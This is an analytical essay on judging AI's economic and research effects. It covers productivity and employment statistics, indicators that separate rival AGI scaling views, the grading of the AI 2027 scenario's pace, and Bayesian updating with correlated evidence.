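Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that it grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest rate since 2020, and by 2.4% over the full year. It has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. Whether that looks unusual depends on the baseline, because it is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

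The first estimate for the third quarter had been 3.6%, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' earlier *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the yearly figure as 2.1%. Such revisions are normal. The Bureau publishes its first estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter, a second about 30 days later and a third about 60 days after that. A question that closes at the end of 2028 and uses third estimates should therefore stop at the second quarter of that year. About 80% of the time, the third estimate is between 1.1 points below the first and 1.4 points above it. Changes can also come much later. The Bureau's December 2026 release included new benchmark data on manufacturing output in 2022 and 2023.

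Building AI infrastructure can also raise output before anyone uses it. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP.

AI's effects on employment are hard to detect in national totals. In June, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The same report lowered the September and October figures by a combined 78,000, a routine revision that averaged 39,000 jobs a month, more than three times the estimated effect of AI.

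Counts of layoffs blamed on AI are also unreliable, because they depend on what companies choose to announce. Employers cited AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May and 1,265 in October. Employers' expectations have been unreliable too. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported a reduction due to AI.

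### Forecasts that depend on the pace of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, asked economists and AI experts what would happen to the US economy if AI progressed at different speeds. In the rapid scenario of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. Wladawsky-Berger lists their forecasts for a world in which it happens:

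| Measure | 2025 baseline | 2030, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | 1% | 2% |
| Labour force participation (share of adults working or looking for work) | 62.6% | 59% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% |

Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that AI experts expected somewhat faster GDP growth of 3.7% in the same scenario. Both groups expect fairly ordinary growth even if AI comes close to meeting many definitions of AGI. If they are right, growth of 2.5% in 2028 would be very weak evidence against an early AGI date. Growth of 6% would surprise both groups and be much more informative.

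The expected fall in participation is easier to distinguish from normal variation, although an ageing population also lowers the rate. But the economists were very uncertain about the size of the fall. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives a range of 54.7% to 62.3% for 2030 in the rapid scenario, and the upper end is almost the same as today's rate.

### How large an effect would be visible in two years?

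Suppose that, without AI, productivity growth in a single year has a standard deviation of one percentage point around its trend. This is optimistic, because recessions and recoveries can cause larger swings. If each year is independent, a two-year average has a standard deviation of 1/√2, or about 0.7 points. That average would have to differ from the trend by about 1.4 points (1.96 × 0.7) to fall outside the range that chance produces 95% of the time.

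*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that nine in ten executives had seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% in total over the next three.

| Effect of AI | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| What executives expect, in Yotzov and colleagues | 0.5 points |
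| Total factor productivity in the economists' rapid scenario | 1 point |
| All the time savings reported in May 2026 become extra output within two years | 1.1 points |
| Effect with a 50% chance of standing out from noise | 1.4 points |
| Effect with an 80% chance of standing out from noise | 2 points |

If AI added one percentage point a year to productivity growth, a two-year average exactly one point above trend would be only 2.7 times as likely as it would be without the AI effect. We would need about four years of data to have an even chance of detecting an effect of this size, and about eight years for an 80% chance. Data revisions matter less than the business cycle, since revising one quarter's annualized growth rate by 1.3 points changes a two-year average by only 0.16 points.

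Comparing industries could produce an answer sooner, because a recession or a change in interest rates affects most of them at once. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses. Goldman's economists find that industries with more AI use tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment. This doesn't prove AI is the cause, since technology companies could be cutting jobs for other reasons. A forecaster should choose the industries in advance and check whether the gap between them was growing before AI tools became common.

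## Which indicators separate the rival scaling views

National statistics may take most of a decade to show what AI is doing to the economy. Forecasters who want an answer sooner need indicators on which the rival views already disagree, but these are hard to find. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, hosted a workshop for people with opposing views, including an *AI 2027* author and Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan calls AI a "normal technology". They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none.

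### What each camp has committed to

The two groups wrote up their shared expectations in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They thought AI might outscore the best people by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They would not have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as top humans, would probably not arrive before 2029.

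Both groups make these predictions, so the outcomes would hardly favour either. Some are also too weak to grade, because a forecaster who only calls something possible isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen. Even a clear benchmark result would leave the dispute open, because Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, while *AI 2027* treats a few of them as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

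One side has since changed its forecasts. In the joint essay, three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. One method gives the end of 2027 by extending the recent trend in a straight line, without assuming that AI speeds up research any further. The camps now disagree about next year, so the search that failed in 2025 would probably succeed today.

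Both camps have commented on Anthropic's data about how far AI has automated the company's research tasks. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the data to a superhuman researcher in late 2027. Narayanan thinks the same kind of chart is no sign that superintelligence is close. He predicts that even automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs "won't lead to any kind of discontinuity", because people will still do the essential work that falls between tasks and can't be fully specified. He cites software development as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained.

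"Discontinuity" needs a threshold before anyone can grade this prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor do, however, accept that the normal technology view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the view only as long as no discontinuity occurs, such as AI that keeps improving itself. A large economic effect would not refute the view, because *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

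The camps also disagree less about adoption than their papers' titles suggest. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. But in the joint essay, both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives. Slow uptake of today's models is therefore consistent with the *AI 2027* view.

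Gary Marcus, who expects a plateau, has ruled out AGI in 2027. The rival views used to nearly agree on this, but the November forecasts differ enough from his to make it a useful test. Marcus would have given nearly 100% to 2027 ending without an AI that can automate all white-collar work, while Lifland and colleagues gave that outcome 35–65%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio in Marcus's favour is between 1/0.65 and 1/0.35, or 1.5 to 2.9. His broader claim, that language models may not improve fast enough to justify the investment in them, cannot be scored because it has no date or threshold.

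In December 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, with a panel of judges to decide. Three of the tasks are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage, who bet that AI would succeed, loses if it fails at more than two tasks, so it must do at least one of these three for him to win. The bet therefore partly tests AI on work that is hard to judge, which is where the scaling views differ most. It is a poor test of progress on coding and other checkable tasks, because Brundage could lose even if AI did all of those perfectly.

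Some economists expect a bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power, to limit how much AI can speed up research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is also sceptical about AI improving itself. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge it. Someone who expects a bottleneck could make the claim checkable by naming a limit and a date, for example by predicting that the overall pace will stay below 2.5 times the historical rate through 2028.

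The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave numbers for 2030, but their forecast of 3.3% growth applies only if AI progresses rapidly, which they considered 14% likely. If progress is slower, the forecast can't be graded.

### Five indicators compared

To compare the views, each indicator needs a specific question. These five use thresholds from the earlier sections where possible:

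- **Revenue:** Anthropic reports at least $60 billion for July to September 2027.
- **Code share:** Anthropic reports that AI wrote at least 95% of its merged lines in the last quarter of 2027.
- **Research speedup:** An outside evaluator estimates that a leading company's overall pace of AI progress in late 2027 is at least three times its 2024–25 pace.
- **Adoption:** The Census Bureau finds that at least 37% of US businesses use AI in late 2028.
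- **Hard-to-verify tasks:** By the end of 2027, METR's staff, without knowing who designed which, rate AI-designed evaluations as useful as those of experienced researchers.

Each percentage in the table is the chance of a "yes" if that column's view is correct. A dagger marks a direction that someone close to the view has published. The other directions, and all the percentages, are rough inferences that a forecaster should replace with their own. The slow-diffusion column assumes that AI itself keeps improving.

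| Indicator | Strong scaling | Weak scaling | Plateau | Slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Fast growth,† 60% | Fast growth, 50% | Little growth, 15% | Moderate growth, 35% |
| Code share | Rises, 85% | Rises, 80% | Rises slowly, 60% | Rises,† 80% |
| Research speedup | Large,† 50% | Modest, 15% | None, 3% | Modest,† 10% |
| Adoption | Fairly fast,† 55% | Fairly fast, 50% | Slow, 35% | Gradual,† 30% |
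| Hard-to-verify tasks | Improve, 60% | Lag,† 30% | Stay poor,† 10% | Lag, 30% |

Under strong scaling, the daggers for revenue and adoption come from Dario Amodei, who expects trillions of dollars in revenue after only a modest lag. The dagger for research comes from Lifland and colleagues, who are closer to this view than to the others, although they expect automated research to drive much of the progress. The dagger for weak scaling comes from Dwarkesh Patel's complaint that models cannot learn on the job, and the dagger for a plateau comes from Marcus's doubts about reliability. The daggers for slow diffusion come from Narayanan and Kapoor.

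**Revenue** separates strong scaling from a plateau fairly well. A "yes" is four times as likely under strong scaling as under a plateau (60% versus 15%). It is only 1.2 times as likely under strong scaling as under weak scaling, so a "yes" would move a reader who began with even odds between those two to only 55% confidence in strong scaling. Companies will buy a useful product whether or not the same methods could eventually produce AGI.

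Combined AI revenue can grow faster even when no company's growth has sped up, so faster revenue growth is less informative than it looks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that annual growth in the leading AI companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised eightfold in the first part of 2026. He attributes this mainly to Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total relative to OpenAI, which had been growing three- to fourfold. For example, suppose one company starts with $9 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold each year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

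**Code share** was once good evidence against a plateau, because few people who expected progress to stall in early 2025 would have predicted today's levels. Further increases would be weak evidence, because a company that already has AI write 90% of its code could reach 95% by using existing tools more widely, even if models stopped improving. A "yes" on this indicator therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 for strong scaling over a plateau, and less than 1.1 for strong scaling over weak scaling.

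**Adoption** below 37% has a 70% chance under slow diffusion, 65% under a plateau and 45% under strong scaling. It would therefore favour slow diffusion over strong scaling by a ratio of 1.6, but would barely separate slow diffusion from a plateau. Low adoption is also compatible with rapid AI progress, so it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

**Research speedup** has the highest likelihood ratio between strong and weak scaling, at 3.3 (50% divided by 15%). However, this ratio depends on what a forecaster who holds the weak scaling view expects AI researchers to achieve. If AGI needs new ideas, a large speedup may help people find them sooner. That forecaster could accept a threefold speedup, bring the AGI date forward by years, and still maintain that scaling alone would never have been enough. Research speedup is therefore better at separating early dates from late ones than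 at showing which theory of scaling is right.

**Hard-to-verify tasks** test the theory more directly. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and the strong scaling view needs the resulting skills to carry over to work that is harder to check. Wiblin argues that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and that the evidence of acceleration is less decisive than it first looks. The likelihood ratio is only 2, because a new method, rather than scale, could make AI better at designing evaluations. A question of this kind also needs a blind comparison, since impressions can change quickly. Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and had reversed his opinion two months later.

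An observation can favour a view under which it was unlikely, if it was even less likely under the rival view. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave the recent speedup at Anthropic less than a 4% chance. The likelihood ratio in favour of the AI Futures view could be nearly 8 if a plateau forecaster would have given the speedup a 0.5% chance, but it would be below 2 if they would have given it 2%. Few people estimate such small probabilities carefully, so it would be unwise to rely on a large ratio between two of them.

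### The best indicator has the worst measurements

Published estimates of coding uplift from late 2025 to spring 2026 range from 1.04x, for the new recruits in METR's trial, to 4x, in Anthropic's staff poll, a 3.8-fold difference. Automated Coder dates of 2028 and 2032 imply uplifts of 6.3x and 2.7x in August 2027, which differ only 2.3-fold. A forecaster's choice of source could therefore affect the uplift figure more than which of the two dates is right.

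Open-source developers and Anthropic's staff do different work with different models, which explains some of the spread in uplift estimates. But the spring estimates for researchers at Anthropic alone still range from about 1.6x to 4x.

The overall pace of progress is also hard to determine. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, roughly a doubling of the pace. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

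Measurement error can erase a stronger indicator's advantage over a weaker one. Suppose an evaluator judging whether the pace has tripled is wrong one time in five. Under strong scaling, the chance of a reported "yes" is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 50%, or 50%. Under weak scaling, it is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 85%, or 29%. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 3.3 to 1.7. If the comparison of AI-designed evaluations is wrong only one time in ten, its ratio falls from 2 to 1.7, so the two indicators are about equally informative.

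### Does repeating the same survey help?

A forecaster could reply that the trend in uplift matters more than its level, and that repeating one company's survey will show the trend if respondents exaggerate equally each time.

The draft question about Anthropic's staff would still give the right result if their exaggeration changed a good deal over the year. It asks whether the reported extra speed, meaning uplift minus one, at least triples in a year. The exaggeration factor is the reported extra speed divided by the true extra speed. On the slower forecast, the true extra speed grows 1.74-fold, so the exaggeration factor would have to rise by 72% to produce a false "yes". On the faster forecast, the true extra speed grows 5.3-fold, so the factor would have to fall by 43% to produce a false "no".

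But the bias may drift by more than this. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported 4x while Kwa estimated 2.5x. The extra speeds are 3 and 1.5, so the exaggeration factor was 2. By autumn, staff informally reported about 12x, an extra speed of 11. There are two outside figures to compare this with:

| Outside estimate for autumn 2026 | Extra speed | Exaggeration factor | Change since spring |
|---|---|---|---|
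| Cotra's guess of about 10x | 9 | 1.2 | −39% |
| About 4x, from the formula linking uplift to overall progress | 3 | 3.7 | +83% |

The drift was just within what the draft question can tolerate if Cotra is right, but if the formula is right, it grew large enough in less than a year to produce a false "yes". This comparison is rough, because the autumn figure did not come from repeating the same poll and neither outside estimate is a direct measurement. The outside estimates may also be wrong and the staff's reports accurate.

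Repeating a survey is still worthwhile, but each round needs a check for bias. The company could give a small sample of staff some real tasks, ask them to predict how long each would take with and without AI, and then randomly assign whether they use AI. This would show whether people exaggerate more than they did a year earlier.

### Combining indicators

Some outcomes are more informative together than separately. Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI differs from automating them, that automating tasks differs from automating a whole process, and that even automating a whole process need not speed up progress. This suggests looking for a company where AI writes nearly all the code but AI progress does not speed up.

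Suppose, as in the table, that the chance of AI writing at least 95% of the code is 85% under strong scaling and 80% under slow diffusion. A high share alone barely helps distinguish the two views. Suppose also that, at a company with such a share, the chance of overall progress staying below twice its 2024–25 pace is 15% under strong scaling and 60% under slow diffusion. The chance of seeing both is then 0.85 × 15%, or 13%, under strong scaling and 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, under slow diffusion. The likelihood ratio is 3.8 in favour of slow diffusion.

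A slow pace alone would be weaker evidence. If the company's share of AI-written code stayed below 95%, a slow pace might have a 60% chance under strong scaling and 70% under slow diffusion. Including the case where the share reaches 95%, the overall chance of a slow pace is 22% under strong scaling and 62% under slow diffusion, a ratio of 2.9. A high share strengthens the evidence because, without it, someone who believes in strong scaling could say that the company had not really tried to use AI.

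These are some other useful combinations, with the view that each would favour:

| What happens | View it favours | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The pace triples on tasks with checkable answers, but AI makes no progress on hard-to-verify tasks | Weak scaling | Reviewers are biased against AI's work |
| AI improves on both kinds of task, but adoption stays below 37% | Slow diffusion over a plateau | High prices or a shortage of chips |
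| Compute keeps growing, but revenue, research pace and hard-to-verify tasks all stall | Plateau | A market crash has cut customers' spending |
| The pace triples and AI matches experts on hard-to-verify tasks, without any new training method | Strong scaling | The company has kept a new method secret |

The last row is the hardest to check because AI companies have good commercial reasons to hide new methods. Someone would need inside access like METR's to settle it.

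Kwa supposes that researchers once spent half their time coding and half on other work, and that they always need the two in the same proportions. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend the whole week on other work and so at most double their total output, including code. At Anthropic, code output rose eightfold, or 4.4-fold after correcting for AI's wordiness. So either other work is not a strict bottleneck, or AI has sped that up too, or much of the additional code is of little use.

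Tracking finished products alongside code would help decide between these explanations. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more shipped software, because human review absorbed the gains. If Anthropic's code output keeps rising while the number of useful experiments stays flat, the extra code is probably contributing little to research. If both rise, the bottleneck explanation becomes much harder to defend.

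### Views that fit any outcome

A view loses its value as a forecast if its supporters can reconcile it with any outcome. Narayanan argues that gains in individual productivity are obvious, but that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He may well be right, since researchers can publish more papers while learning less. But his argument also means that no speedup measured before 2030 has to count against his view.

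A missed prediction in the AI Futures forecasts could be excused in a different way, because the forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They would be easier to grade if Lifland and colleagues said now how long a pause would have to be, and at how many companies, before the forecasts no longer applied.

A forecaster can also retreat from a claim about speed to one about direction. Williams divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterward. Each claim combines a direction with a speed. If someone predicts automated research by 2028 and it doesn't happen, their prediction about speed has failed, but they could still say in 2029 that the world is heading that way, and no evidence available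 then could prove them wrong.

Hindsight causes a similar problem. Mowshowitz says that the acceleration at Anthropic had been obvious, and that anyone who made a major update because of METR's report must have made a mistake earlier. Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a range of 1.15x to 1.3x. His forecast was probably too low, but it is easier to learn from than a claim made in hindsight because readers can measure its error.

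After many people found GPT-5 disappointing, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this was not a good reason to accept their view, even though it seemed to support it. They think the effects of AI depend on how people adopt it, which implies that a model's strength or weakness is not evidence for or against their view.

The best protection against stretching a view to fit any result is to make each forecaster divide 100% probability among the possible outcomes. Suppose an evaluator will report whether the pace of progress at the end of 2027 is below 2x, between 2x and 3x, or above 3x. A forecaster who says their view fits all three equally well has to give each 33%. A rival gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. If the pace turns out to be below 2x, the result favors the rival by a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If it is above 3x, the result favors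 the first forecaster by 3.3, but only because the rival gave that outcome just 10%. If both forecasters had given each outcome 33%, no result would favor either of them.

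## How to score the indicators and revise the date

Once indicators begin to resolve, a forecaster has to use the results to revise the date. The *AI 2027* team has done this publicly several times since the scenario came out in April 2025, so its gradings are a good worked example.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

The AI Futures Project expresses its results as a "pace of progress". A pace of 1x means that events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5x means they are moving half as fast. The team then stretches or compresses the rest of the scenario's timeline to match.

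For a single prediction, a simple estimate of the pace is the time the scenario took to reach some level divided by the time the world took. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after the story begins. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so the pace was roughly 0.4x. Lifland has put the team's own grade for valuation at 44%.

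In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025:

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome | Compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | Well behind |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
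| Time horizon | The corrected central line | 1.04 times that pace | On pace |
| AI's speedup of software research | A rise from the April 2025 level | About the level the team had originally assumed for April | Behind |
| Compute | Seven separate predictions | Mostly as predicted, but probably no training run larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

Overall, the team put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. SWE-bench was the most surprising benchmark, since scores rose by only 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Even at the end of the year, the best score was about 81%.

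### Turning a pace into a date

The conversion takes one line:

New date = start + (scenario's date − start) / pace

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project writes this as (2027 − 2025.25) × (1/0.75) + 2025.25. The team published the scenario at the beginning of April 2025 (2025.25) and uses the beginning of 2027 as the scenario's date for the Automated Coder. At 75% of the pace, the 21 months between those dates become 28, which puts the Automated Coder in August 2027, or "mid-2027" in the team's wording.

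The end point is debatable because the trajectory the team used to grade time horizons puts a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in March 2027. Starting from March would give October 2027 instead of August.

The scenario then takes the rest of 2027 to get from automated coding to superintelligence, so the same formula gives a date for that too:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder | Superintelligence |
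|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Low end of the February range | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | February's headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's figure in August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | High end of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

These dates assume that the pace stays constant. In February the team expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. Including this slowdown in its model moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028, and superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

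The pace is also an average since April 2025, so it responds slowly when progress speeds up. At 65%, the world had covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025. At 75%, it had covered 12.4 months by mid-August 2026. It therefore covered 6.5 scenario months in the 7.5 months between those dates, a pace of 87%. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in June 2027. However, this calculation treats the two gradings as comparable, and the team changed its method between them.

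### How the grader's choices change the grade

The first choice is how to average the predictions. To limit the weight of the seven compute predictions, the team averaged by category, which gave 58–66% depending on whether it used means or medians. Averaging all 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. At 84%, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2027, 11 months earlier than at 58%, even though the evidence is the same.

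The team had a good reason to average by category, because it was mostly uncertain about what a given amount of compute would achieve and it could track AI's abilities directly. Averaging over individual predictions can also hide slow progress outside compute. If compute had been exactly on pace, a mean of 75% would imply that the other eight predictions averaged only 53%. A forecaster should still choose the weights before seeing the results, because either method is easy to defend afterwards.

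By August the grade had risen to 70–90%, partly because the team changed what it graded. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also left out the leading Chinese company's compute budget for lack of data. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it also removed the poor SWE-bench result. Grading the old list again alongside the new one would have shown how much of the rise came from faster progress.

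**A revised baseline** can distort a grade even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scenario starts with AI making research 1.2x as fast and predicts 1.4x by the end of the year. The forecasters later decide that the year started at 1.0x and ended at 1.2x. The pace of progress is then zero if measured from the original baseline, but exactly as predicted if measured from the corrected one, since the speedup rose by 0.2.

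The *AI 2027* team lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, and Kokotajlo thinks the resulting grade was harsh because uplift then grew about as fast as he had expected. But he had expected uplift to be higher by now, so both the level and the growth rate deserve a grade.

Some predictions should not affect the date. The team's largest error in August was about public salience, or how prominent AI was in people's minds. It measured this with a survey and wonders whether it picked the wrong one. A better survey might improve the scenario's overall grade, but public awareness has little effect on the speed of AI research, so it should not count towards the pace used to revise an AGI date.

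### A tally of 53 predictions

An independent tracker, run by a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the team, sorts 53 of the scenario's predictions by status. About a year after publication, the results were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. Excluding the untestable predictions raises the share to 61%, and also excluding the "emerging" ones raises it to 87%. All three percentages describe the same evidence, and none can be converted into a date, because a count of successes does not measure how early or late the predicted events happened.

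A tally also gives easy predictions as much weight as hard ones. The *AI 2027* team concedes that one of its correct predictions, about training models to follow a written specification, was already true when it published the scenario.

The tracker is more useful for showing which kinds of prediction succeeded than for calculating an average pace, which would hide the differences between them. Most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, while several about security and government came true early. For example, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before a model in the scenario could do so.

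### The predictions for the end of 2026

The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 are almost due, and the results so far vary widely. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed the predicted $55 billion by the end of July, at least five months early. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's speed-up of research is also five months ahead of the scenario.

Time horizons are well behind the predicted three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% success. The best public models reach about 27 hours at 50% success. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will take almost eight more months to reach 120 hours at 50% success, and longer at 80%. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, which may exaggerate the shortfall.

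The research speedup also shows how a date based on one indicator can be wrong. Being five months ahead in November 2026 means the world took 19 months to reach what the scenario reached in 24, a pace of 1.26x. At that pace, the formula puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in August 2026, but no company is known to have had one then. Either the speedup is smaller than it looks, or an Automated Coder requires more than the scenario assumed.

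### Updating on two indicators at once

With the pace method, a reader assumes that one scenario is roughly right and estimates only how fast it is unfolding. A reader who is undecided between rival views can instead use Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each view by how likely the result was under that view, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a reader gives 25% to each of the four scaling views, and two of the previous section's indicators come out "yes": Anthropic's revenue passes $60 billion in the third quarter of 2027, and a leading company's pace of AI progress triples. The chances of a "yes" are the rough estimates from that section, and the AGI probabilities are invented for this example.

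| View | Chance that revenue passes | Chance that the pace triples | AGI by end of 2030 | AGI by end of 2035 | AGI by end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling | 60% | 50% | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Weak scaling | 50% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Plateau | 15% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Slow diffusion | 35% | 10% | 20% | 45% | 65% |

If the indicators are independent within each view, the reader can multiply the two chances. For strong scaling, 60% × 50% is 30%, and for a plateau, 15% × 3% is 0.45%.

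But the coding agents that speed up Anthropic's research are also products that it sells, so both indicators partly measure the same thing. Suppose that, under all four views, revenue has a 90% chance of passing $60 billion if the pace triples. The chance of both results is then 0.9 × 50%, or 45%, under strong scaling and 0.9 × 3%, or 2.7%, under a plateau. The 0.9 appears in every row and cancels out, so someone who already knows that the pace has tripled learns nothing about the four views from the revenue result.

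| | Before | Revenue result only | Both, as if independent | Both, allowing for the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling | 25% | 38% | 72% | 64% |
| Weak scaling | 25% | 31% | 18% | 19% |
| Plateau | 25% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Slow diffusion | 25% | 22% | 8% | 13% |
| Median AGI date | Late 2036 | Spring 2034 | Early 2031 | End of 2031 |

To get each median, the reader averages the four views' AGI probabilities using the new weights and finds the date when the average crosses 50%. Treating the indicators as independent makes that date about nine months too early. It also makes a more serious error by giving the plateau view a weight of 1% instead of 4%.

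The error grows with each added indicator that moves with the others. If the reader also counts two more revenue figures that nearly always move with Anthropic's, and gives them the same likelihoods, the probability of the plateau view falls below 0.1%. That is about one fiftieth of what it should be, although the reader has learned almost nothing new.

Ignoring the link also causes mistakes when the results disagree. If the revenue indicator passes but the pace does not triple, treating the indicators as independent leaves the probability of strong scaling at 25%. Allowing for the link lowers it to 17% and raises weak scaling to 41%, because that combination is less likely under strong scaling.

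One way to avoid double counting is to enter the results one at a time, estimating how likely each new result was under each view given the results already entered. If the probabilities are similar across all the views, the forecaster can leave the new result out.

The AI Futures Project's own methods overlap in this way. In August, Kokotajlo found it interesting that the pace method agreed with the three anchors for the Automated Coder, but some agreement was likely because the pace method also grades uplift, revenue and time horizons. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher, and most relied on data from Anthropic or from METR's study of the company. If Anthropic's data are misleading, most of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

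### What a forecaster's record is worth

The website AI Digest asked people at the start of 2025 to predict where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
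| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

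The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but revenue was almost twice the median forecast. This was partly because the question's starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected 3.4-fold growth from the number given, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion. On a ratio scale, the outdated starting value therefore accounts for roughly half the error.

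The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose. A Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, is a simple way to grade such forecasts:

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3 = 0.26

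A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The median forecast scored slightly worse than that, even though it was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions. Three questions are far too few to judge any forecaster, but the score gives a 60% forecast only partial credit when it is right.

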